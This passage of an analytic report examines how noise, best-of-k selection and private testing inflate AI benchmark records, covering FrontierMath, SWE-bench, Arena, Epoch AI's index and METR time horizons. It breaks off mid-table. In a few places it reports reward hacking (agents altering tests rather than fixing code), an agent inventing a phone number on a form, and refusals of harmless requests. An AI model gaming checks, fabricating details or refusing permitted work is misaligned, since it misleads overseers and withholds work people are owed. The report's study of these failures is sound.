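Earlier evidence suggested that each doubling of the number of runs adds a constant amount to pass@k, which would eventually bring any benchmark to 100%. Here the gains shrank from 5.4 points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last, and the researcher guessed that pass@k would level off below 50%.

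As a check, the researcher picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. GPT-5 might still be able to solve any one of them, since a problem with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts. But it is very unlikely that most of the ten had success rates that high.

### Problems that any model has solved

Pass@k pools the attempts of one model, while a union counts every task that any model has solved in any run. Epoch AI pooled 127 FrontierMath runs in October 2025 and found that models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The best score from a single run at the time was 29%.

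| Group of runs | Runs | Problems solved at least once | Problems solved by no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models from Epoch AI's regular testing | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |
| All runs | 127 | 57% | – |

The frontier score is the highest average score that any single run gets across the problems. The union takes the best result from any run on each problem and averages those results, so it can never be lower than the frontier score. Adding runs can raise the union but never lower it, so a union from 127 runs shouldn't be compared with one from 20.

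Different models mostly solved the same problems. Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by more than one group, and GPT-5's 32 runs added only one problem to the union. ChatGPT Agent added the most, probably because it was the only model that could search the web.

Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds raises human scores too. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which eight teams of strong mathematicians tried 23 of the questions. The model o4-mini beat the average team but not the combined score of all eight, so whether AI was ahead depended on how the organisers combined the teams' results.

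The Epoch AI researcher argued that a union gives an early view of what models will soon do reliably. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a best FrontierMath score of 40.7% by the end of 2025, which was still well below the union. In June 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported 87% for Claude Fable 5.

That last score comes from a revised version of the benchmark. The revision corrected 123 problems and removed five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI puts the old version's error rate at 43% and now rescales old scores so that 57% counts as 100%. On that scale, the best single run in October 2025 scored about 51% and the best model at the end of the year scored about 71%, which makes the rise to 87% look much smoother.

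The union of problems solved as of October 2025 was also 57%, so the models of that time may together have already solved nearly every problem with a correct answer key. The match could be partly a coincidence, since a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a flawed problem. But Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that about 20% of the problems were out of reach no longer holds, because it assumed that only 10% of the problems had errors.

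On Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, the gap between single scores and the union of solved problems has almost closed. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both (pass@2). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that model's score on the revised set as 98%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology reporter henry wrote in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that it had also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

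When a score rises, the union of all problems that any model had solved before can help explain the gain. If the problems behind the gain were already in the union, models have become more reliable, and if no model had ever solved them, models can do something new.

### Best case or repeatable success?

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that measuring the frontier requires measuring best-case performance, or what an agent can do with enough resources to get around incidental failures. They think large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. They want early warning of capabilities that agents show today only under favourable conditions but that may soon be common.

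They tested this approach by asking an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Writing and submitting the app took about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. On a benchmark that allowed no human help, this attempt would probably have counted as a failure.

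This was one run, which cost about $1,000. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that when success is unlikely, a single success shows that a task is feasible but not what to expect from a typical attempt. They recommend also reporting pass@k or the success rate per dollar where testers can afford it. They warn against using such tests to rank agents, because results can vary more between runs than between agents.

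METR uses a stricter criterion. It fits a curve to an agent's success rate across tasks of different lengths and reports the length at which the curve crosses 50%, called the agent's time horizon. One success in six runs counts as a success rate of one sixth, so occasional luck adds little to the time horizon.

Still, a 50% success rate is a low standard for work that people want to hand over. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warns that a 50% time horizon doesn't mean people can delegate tasks of that length. If mistakes are serious and hard to spot, a task may need a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating.

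The required success rate strongly affects when a capability seems to arrive. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that the tasks a model could do 80% of the time were about a quarter as long as those it could do half the time. With task length doubling every seven months, models would take about 14 months to go from doing a task half the time to doing it 80% of the time. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from model performance, puts the lengths at about 40 minutes for 80% success and two hours for 50%. At the same pace, that threefold difference implies a delay of about 11 months.

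A 20% criterion would bring the date forward by a similar amount, since METR's curve is symmetrical. But the curve has only two parameters, so METR can't fit its top and bottom separately, and the 20% figure is partly an assumption. At the other extreme, METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken, because no model could reach 99% if 2% were broken.

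Best-case performance is the right measure when people can check a result easily and need it only once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a collection of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets software verify each step. Once the software accepts a proof, the conjecture is settled, however many attempts failed before it. If a model succeeded in 1% of attempts and each attempt cost $300, a proof would cost $30,000 on average, which might be a low price for solving a famous problem.

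Epoch AI gives each model only one scored attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It lists proofs from its additional attempts separately and doesn't count them towards any model's score. This separates which problems AI has solved from how often a given model solves such problems, whereas a union would merge the two.

A dependable worker has to succeed repeatedly. An agent with a 50% success rate completes five tasks in a row only 3% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent with a 98% success rate. Repeated attempts don't solve this problem unless someone can tell which attempt worked. If an agent has a 5% success rate and nobody can check its answers, ten attempts produce ten answers that are nearly all wrong. Pass@k therefore measures a model combined with a reliable checker, which many kinds of work lack.

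### When failures are accidental

The argument for taking the highest result is stronger if errors mostly lower the score. An agent that can do a task may still fail because a server crashes, because it refuses a harmless request, or because the tester gave it poor tools, while an agent that can't do the task will rarely write a correct proof by accident. In that case, incidental failures pull down the average, and the best run is closer to what the agent can do without them.

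Suppose faults spoil 30% of runs, and a capable agent succeeds in all the others. An incapable agent succeeds only by accident. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

| Attempts | Capable agent | Incapable agent, 0.1% accidental success | Incapable agent, 1% accidental success | Incapable agent, 5% accidental success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 97% | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
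| 10 | over 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 3% | 26% | 79% |

Three attempts are enough to detect most capable agents. Further attempts detect few more and keep increasing the chance that an incapable agent will pass. The best-run rule therefore works well with a few attempts, or with many if accidental success is extremely rare.

Counting successes is better than checking whether there was at least one. In ten attempts, the capable agent should succeed about seven times and has only about a 0.01% chance of succeeding exactly once. An agent that succeeds by accident 1% of the time has a 9% chance of exactly one success. A single success in ten attempts is therefore much more likely to be an accident than a capable agent's bad luck, at least if faults affect each run independently.

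A model's highest score on a whole benchmark can overstate its ability even if faults only lower scores. Suppose a model would score 60% without faults, faults reduce its average to 54%, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of three points. The best of five runs would average 57.5%, and the best of 20 would average 59.6%, but the best of 100 would average 61.5%, which is too high. The number of runs needed to get close to 60% depends on how common faults are, and a tester who knew that could correct the average instead.

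Evaluators can often remove the faults directly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* provides for up to 30 retries when a connection to a model fails, and for manual review of any question that fails every time. Kapoor and colleagues had people deal with obstacles unrelated to the agent's ability. Both methods recover lost successes without giving the model extra attempts at questions it answered wrongly.

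Weak elicitation (poor prompts, tools or tuning for bringing out an ability) is harder to fix because it affects every run with the same setup. EconoTimes (2026) reports an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments function. The organisation that runs the test recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. Rerunning the test with the standard software, however many times, would probably not close that gap.

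This supports taking the best result across setups more than it supports taking the best result across reruns. Epoch AI's capability index nearly does the former by using each model's best setting on each benchmark. But on the tests it administers itself, Epoch AI runs most models several times and averages the results, for example over eight runs on MATH Level 5.

Averaging each setting's runs before taking the maximum reduces how much luck can inflate the result. If scores vary by four points between runs and five settings are equally good, the best of five single runs will be 4.7 points too high on average, while the best of five 16-run averages will be only 1.2 points too high. For results that Epoch AI takes from other leaderboards and from developers, the size of this reduction depends on how those testers ran the benchmark.

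Using the maximum is also easier to justify when missing a capability would be worse than overstating one, so a developer might score a safety test by the model's best run.

### When successes are accidental

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random gets each question right 25% of the time. After ten runs, it will have answered about 94% of the questions correctly at least once. Epoch AI's index rescales such tests so that random guessing scores zero. This corrects the average score, but the same rescaling would only lower the 94% to about 92%. FrontierMath avoids this problem because most of its answers are large integers or complicated expressions that a model would almost never guess.

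A faulty grader has a similar effect. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, a model that always answers wrongly has a 63% chance of passing a task at least once in 100 attempts. In programming, pass@k usually counts programs that pass a set of automatic tests. A program can pass these tests and still contain errors they don't cover, and a model is more likely to produce such a program if it has more attempts.

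Real-world approval can be just as coarse. Apple accepted the app in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment even though its sound switch did nothing and the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one.

Agents can also get a high score by exploiting the scoring itself, which is known as reward hacking. For example, an agent might change the tests instead of fixing the program. Kapoor and colleagues found that reward hacking was common in experiments where agents worked entirely by themselves. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may contain reward hacking. Human reviewers then check those runs and decide whether to rescore them.

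Reward hacking is especially damaging to a union or best-run score. If an agent finds an exploit in one run out of 50, the average barely changes, but that run can set the maximum. If the flaw is in the benchmark's software and affects every task, a single such run could raise the union to 100%.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Some harmful outputs matter even if they occur only once in millions of conversations. A safety test with a few hundred or a few thousand queries will probably miss outputs this rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, to predict them from small tests.

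Instead of recording whether a query produced the harmful output, they measured the probability that it would. If the probabilities for n queries are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is pass@k with a different success rate for each attempt. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output give a 63% chance of at least one.

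Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high the top probabilities will be in a larger set of queries. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution. The top scores then lie roughly on a straight line on a suitable chart, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

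So −ln p for the most dangerous query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the output, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The factor is then two thirds, and the forecast chance is 0.2% for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

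Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

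The extreme-value method, which fits a line to the highest scores, had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and underestimated the danger 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which Jones and colleagues could calculate directly. In a smaller experiment, they generated 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of information. The method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Forecasts from counted answers could be subject to the winner's curse, because they rely on the ten queries with the highest measured rates, some of which may be high by chance.

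The largest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, so the step from a thousand queries to billions remains untested. The method also assumes that real-world queries resemble those in the test. Attackers adjust their queries when a model refuses, so the real probabilities could rise faster than forecast.

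## Do public leaderboards show the effect?

The effect does appear, at least on leaderboards for language models. Across 14 benchmarks, researchers estimate that luck adds between 0.1 and 3.9 points to the top score, and on many tests it is unclear which of the leading models is best. Older studies of image recognition found little sign of the effect, but they used tests with thousands of images, where the theory predicts only a small error.

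A top score can also be too high because the developer tuned the model to the test, or because the training data contained the test questions. These errors can be much larger than those caused by noise.

### How much luck is in a winning score?

*SOTA or Luck?* estimates how far the winning model's score exceeds that model's own true capability on each of the 14 benchmarks. The estimate is above one point on seven of them. As explained earlier, the measured frontier is too high by at most this amount.

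On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%. Luck accounts for an estimated 0.9 points of that score. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the seven may still have been real improvements, since the records they beat also contained luck, but such small increases are weak evidence of progress.

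The most direct check would be to give each winner new questions. *SOTA or Luck?* approximates this by splitting each benchmark's tasks into two random halves, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. Across 200 splits of each benchmark, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so the error on full benchmarks would be roughly 1.7 points or less.

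This check isolates luck quite well, because a model trained on the benchmark or tuned to its style would normally do equally well on both halves.

### Is the winner really the best model?

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, estimates how often the top-ranked model is truly the best. It uses data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models. Over repeated random draws of the test prompts, the top-ranked model was the best one 0% to 58% of the time.

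The 95% interval around each model's score doesn't reveal this problem, because it applies to one model chosen in advance. The paper therefore replaces the single winner with a set of plausible winners, using a method called multiple comparisons with the best. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. Score every model on every prompt.
2. Draw a new test of the same length at random from the existing prompts, allowing repeats. Use the same draw for all models, so that an easy draw helps everyone.
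3. For every pair of models, calculate how much the gap between their scores has changed from the original test. Record the largest change.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and find the margin that the largest change exceeds in only 5% of draws.
5. Keep every model whose original score is within this margin of the top score.

If the top score is 80% and the margin is three points, the set contains every model that scored at least 77%. The model that is actually best has about a 95% chance of being in the set, because it would be left out only if noise had shifted the gap between its score and the top score by more than the margin. The margin has to hold for all pairs of models at once because nobody knows in advance which model will score highest.

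On the six leaderboard tasks in the study, these sets contained 8 to 35 models. The results for SWE-bench Verified are similar. When *SOTA or Luck?* redrew the benchmark's tasks, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%. The paper's method puts 13 models in the top group.

A leaderboard can rank the wrong model first even when its estimate of the frontier is close. If 20 models have true capabilities within two points of one another, the wrong one will usually come first on a short test, but it will be at most two points worse than the best. The error matters more to a developer who wants credit for first place than to someone who wants to know roughly what AI can do.

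The winner's rank is more stable when the test is longer. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a leaderboard for search systems with 5,793 queries. In 1,000 random redraws of the queries, the top system never fell below third place.

### Best on average, but not on most tasks

A model can also deserve first place but have a weaker lead than its rank suggests. Oh (2026) argues in *Position* that readers take "state of the art" to mean more than the highest average score. They may also expect the lead to be sizeable, to hold on most tasks, and to survive small changes to the benchmark.

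Oh turned these expectations into three tests for any pair of models:

- **Effect size:** the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks must exceed 0.2.
- **Win rate:** the model with the higher average must win on more than 60% of tasks.
- **Breakdown point:** reversing the order must require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points in two subjects and loses by 2 points in eight others. A leads by 0.8 points on average, but it fails all three tests. Its effect size is about 0.14, it wins in only 20% of subjects, and removing either of the subjects it won puts B ahead.

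Oh applied the tests to ten benchmarks for language, speech, vision, video, tables and time series, comparing up to 20 top models on each. In about 52% of roughly 1,700 comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one test. The rate was 39% on MMLU and 44% on LiveBench, which both test language models, and 75% on one measure of time-series forecasting. On MMLU, the rate was highest in comparisons among the top ten models.

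These failures are not direct evidence of luck. In the example, A would probably beat B again on new questions in the same ten subjects, because it really is better on average. Oh found that the failure rate on MMLU stayed about the same whether the benchmark included seven subjects or all 57, and attributed the failures to differences between subjects. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini also found that model rankings vary substantially across MMLU's subjects.

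The results also suggest that a different model might have set the record if the benchmark's designers had chosen a different mix of subjects. Oh recommends that researchers write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time.

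Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and then published only one. From January to March 2025, they counted ten private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, or 43 from Meta if the separate ranking for models that interpret images is included. The conference version of the paper reports that the developer with 27 versions then released a model that entered the ranking in second place.

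Singh and colleagues identified the private models by asking each one who had trained it, so some of the attributions may be wrong. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

To test the effect of luck, researchers submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so at least part of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

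A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that testing 20 versions and releasing the best would add about 50 points. LMArena, the company that runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

Most of this disagreement is about what counts as bias. Singh and colleagues show that a score based on n votes between equally good models has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The table splits the gain from choosing the best of 50 versions, using this figure and the exact expected maximum.

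| True differences between versions | Winner's average lead over a typical version (points) | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Standard deviation of 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

Singh and colleagues give higher totals, 17.7 and about 56 points, because they use the approximation √(2 ln N), where N is the number of versions. But the gain from luck in the first row is close to LMArena's estimate. When the versions truly differ, the total gain is much larger, and most of it is real.

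LMArena argues that helping developers find their best version is a benefit of the site. This is reasonable if we only want to know how well the released model does on Arena. Like the lucky training run discussed earlier, the best version really has the ability that the test measures. But testing many versions is unfair to developers who submit only one, and it can rank a generally weaker family of models above a stronger one.

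Close rankings on Arena can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model is first. The method searches for the votes that matter most, so losing the same number at random would rarely have this effect.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish the scores of all private versions and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena adopted neither proposal. Its *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 allowed any developer to test multiple versions. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

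How much this rule helps depends on whether the old votes still count. If all 27 of Meta's versions had been equally good and had received 3,000 votes each, the best score would have been about 13 points too high on average. Adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones would reduce the excess to about eight points, and counting only the new votes would remove it.

The rules have since become stricter in some respects. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treats the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until it has enough new votes, no matter how many versions the developer tested. A developer that wants a score published before the full release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one Arena tested.

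The later policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions and withdraw them, with no limit on the number. Arena shares the results of these tests only with the developer. But once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop the test and will publish the score.

### Luck, contamination and tuning

Meta's case also involved deliberate tuning. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena described Meta's Llama 4 entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena added the downloadable version as a separate entry. New votes would correct any luck in the customised model's score, but voters would probably still favour its style.

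Contamination is a different problem, in which test questions or close copies of them appear in a model's training data, so the model can answer them from memory. The three causes respond differently to further testing.

| Why the score is high | Same questions again | New questions of the same kind | A different test of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in one run | Advantage disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
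| Luck in the choice of questions | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Contamination | Remains | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Tuning to the style of the test | Remains | Remains | Shrinks |

A lower score on new questions doesn't by itself show whether the old score was inflated by contamination or by luck in the choice of questions, because either would make the score fall. The size of the fall can help distinguish them. On SWE-bench Verified, a score of 79% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so luck could hardly explain a fall of ten points. If a model does equally well on two random halves of the old test but much worse on new questions, the likely causes are contamination or harder questions. Keeping a benchmark private guards against contamination, but *SOTA or Luck?* points out that it doesn't reduce the effect of luck.

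To measure how much tuning for Arena can raise a model's win rate, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena conversations. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7% and the 70% version won 49.9%. On MMLU, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the Arena data didn't make the model better in general.

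LMArena objects that a language model judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have voted on Arena. The size of the effect on Arena scores is therefore uncertain. Still, developers could benefit from seeing Arena's prompts in advance, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

### Why older tests showed so little

The best-known evidence against a large effect predates today's language models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as possible.

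Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts:

fall in accuracy = adaptation to the old test + difference between the two sets of images + luck in the new test

Luck in the new ImageNet test could account for only about one point of the drop in accuracy. Adaptation to the old test was also an unlikely explanation, because newer models had had more opportunity to adapt but lost less accuracy. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of the new images, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

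The order of the models barely changed, but the leading ImageNet model fell from first to third and the fourth-place model rose to first. The two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

The theory predicts this result. The original ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so a score of 83% has a standard error of only 0.17 points. Even if all 66 models in the study had been equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would have been about 0.4 points too high. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about 11 times as large.

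Data from Kaggle contests show a similar pattern. Contestants can usually check their progress on a public ranking, but a separate test decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compared the two rankings in more than 100 contests and found little evidence that contestants had adapted substantially to the public test. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and final scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

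One exception comes from a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson. A team led the public ranking after adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, but it finished eighth on the final test, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

A separate final test prevents this kind of adaptation, but Møllersen and Holsbø's analysis of Kaggle contests shows that it doesn't remove the winner's curse. Comparing public and final rankings therefore can't measure how much of the final winning score is due to luck.

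The lift is also smaller when models make the same mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. They calculated that this similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models before the risk of a large error becomes unacceptable.

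Their analysis also shows that deliberate tuning can cause larger errors than chance. If researchers choose k models without looking at a test of n questions, the largest error is on the order of √((ln k)/n). If they use the scores to decide which models to combine, it can grow to about √(k/n). With 100 models and 10,000 questions, the first formula gives about two percentage points and the second gives ten.

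Similarity among the models may help explain why luck seems to add so little to the top score on SWE-bench Verified. If the 13 models in the top group were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about three points too high on average, which is more than three times the estimate in *SOTA or Luck?*.

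## How much do noise and selection affect the measured trend?

Luck could make the measured frontier reach a threshold up to about two months early on Epoch AI's capability index and about two and a half months early on METR's time horizon. Luck has much less effect on the slope of either trend, and its effect is far too small to explain why the index's rate of progress nearly doubled around 2024. The version of the test and the shape of the curve usually affect forecasts more than luck in the top score does.

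### How Epoch AI builds its index

The ECI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, assuming that:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, where models write machine learning code, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

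The slope also determines how much a lucky score inflates the ECI estimate from a single benchmark. Near 50%, a score that is five percentage points too high would inflate the estimate by about one point on ARC-AGI, but 2.5 on WeirdML. Combining many benchmarks reduces this error, though some models' ECI scores remain very uncertain. For example, the 90% interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 140.5 to 157.8.

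Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using a Bayesian method that finds which combinations of values are plausible given the data. A model's ECI score is the average of its plausible capability values, and the 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. The method starts by treating all capabilities within a very wide range as equally likely. It therefore doesn't pull a surprisingly high score back towards the scores of similar models, so the chart shows a lucky record without correcting for the luck.

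The scale needs two fixed points, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no error bars, and every other model's error bar describes its position relative to them.

Epoch AI measures the current pace by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning models that set records from March 2023 to February 2025.

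### How early could the index cross a threshold?

After the first reasoning model, there were 12 increases in the record. Three of them were smaller than one point:

| New record | Previous record | Increase (points) | 90% interval of the new record |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, June 2025 | o3 | 0.45 | 145.97–151.30 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | GPT-5 | 0.29 | 148.88–152.47 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.77 | 159.33–165.76 |

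These intervals extend about two to three points either way, so the older model in each pair could easily be the better one. The increases were so small that they hardly changed the frontier. Luck matters more if it raises the highest score in the whole group.

The noise estimated earlier for the leading models of September 2026 is about 1.8 points. If five equally good models had independent errors of that size, the highest score among them would be about 2.1 points too high on average. With the frontier rising 14 points a year, the measured frontier would then reach a threshold about 1.8 months early.

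This is probably an upper estimate, partly because the leading models' errors are unlikely to be independent. GPT-5.1, which scores 149.63, has an interval only 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5's is 6.4 points wide. Some of the extra width probably comes from uncertainty about how far the scale stretches above GPT-5, which would shift all the leading models' scores together. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the lead would fall to about 1.3 months.

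The scores of the top four models also suggest shared errors. If four equally good models had independent errors of 1.8 points, their highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 3.7 points. The actual difference was 1.4 points. This is only weak evidence, because we picked these four models for having similar scores.

Assuming five equal models is also generous for September 2026, when the fifth-best model was 3.6 points behind the leader. The top models have been closer together at other times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found the top ten within about 0.2 units of one another on its original scale, equivalent to a little over four months of progress.

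The estimate leaves out the luck that comes from using each model's best result across settings. Taking the best result raises scores most for models with many settings, but Epoch AI does the same for the two fixed models, so some of the effect cancels out.

Changes to the index provide a rough check. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, new results can shift scores even for models whose own results haven't changed. In the data for Epoch AI's analysis of models released up to December 2025, o3-pro scored 148.75 and was the first model to cross 148, on 10 June 2025. In the September 2026 data, o3-pro scores 147.51, so the first model to cross 148 is GPT-5, released 58 days later on 7 August.

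Whether versions of a model are counted separately can matter even more. The older data have a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132.32 and a date of 24 May 2024. The newer data give 127.17 for a May version and 132.69 for a September version. This change moves the first crossing of 132 to 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

The slope is much more stable than these dates. If we lower Claude Fable 5's record score by two points and refit the line to the 13 records, the slope falls only from 14.2 to 13.7 points a year.

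### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's current test has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR measures the length of most tasks by paying skilled people to do them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For the others, it relies mainly on expert estimates.

The success curve that METR fits to each model's results is:

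chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight, so that skill at one kind of task doesn't count too much.

To get error bars, METR resamples the task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts, and recalculates the time horizon each time. The error bars therefore include both item sampling error and run variance. METR estimates the trend by fitting a line to the logarithm of the time horizon for models that set a record when they came out.

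In January 2026, one of the measure's main developers wrote for METR that the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction. Since this is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about half a doubling. If five equally good models had independent errors, the longest measured time horizon would on average be about 0.59 doublings, or 50%, too long. At METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, the measured frontier would reach a threshold about 78 days early.

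The true figure is probably smaller here too, because all the models attempt the same tasks and so their errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the lead would be 55 days. The shared error would typically move the crossing by another 47 days in either direction.

METR also tests fewer models than Epoch AI covers, so fewer models could set a record by luck. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete list of the most capable models. In May 2026, for example, it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. If METR doesn't test the first model to reach a threshold, its data will date the crossing too late.

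### What changed when METR revised its test

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also corrected or removed faulty tasks and moved to different testing software. Some estimates changed a lot:

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
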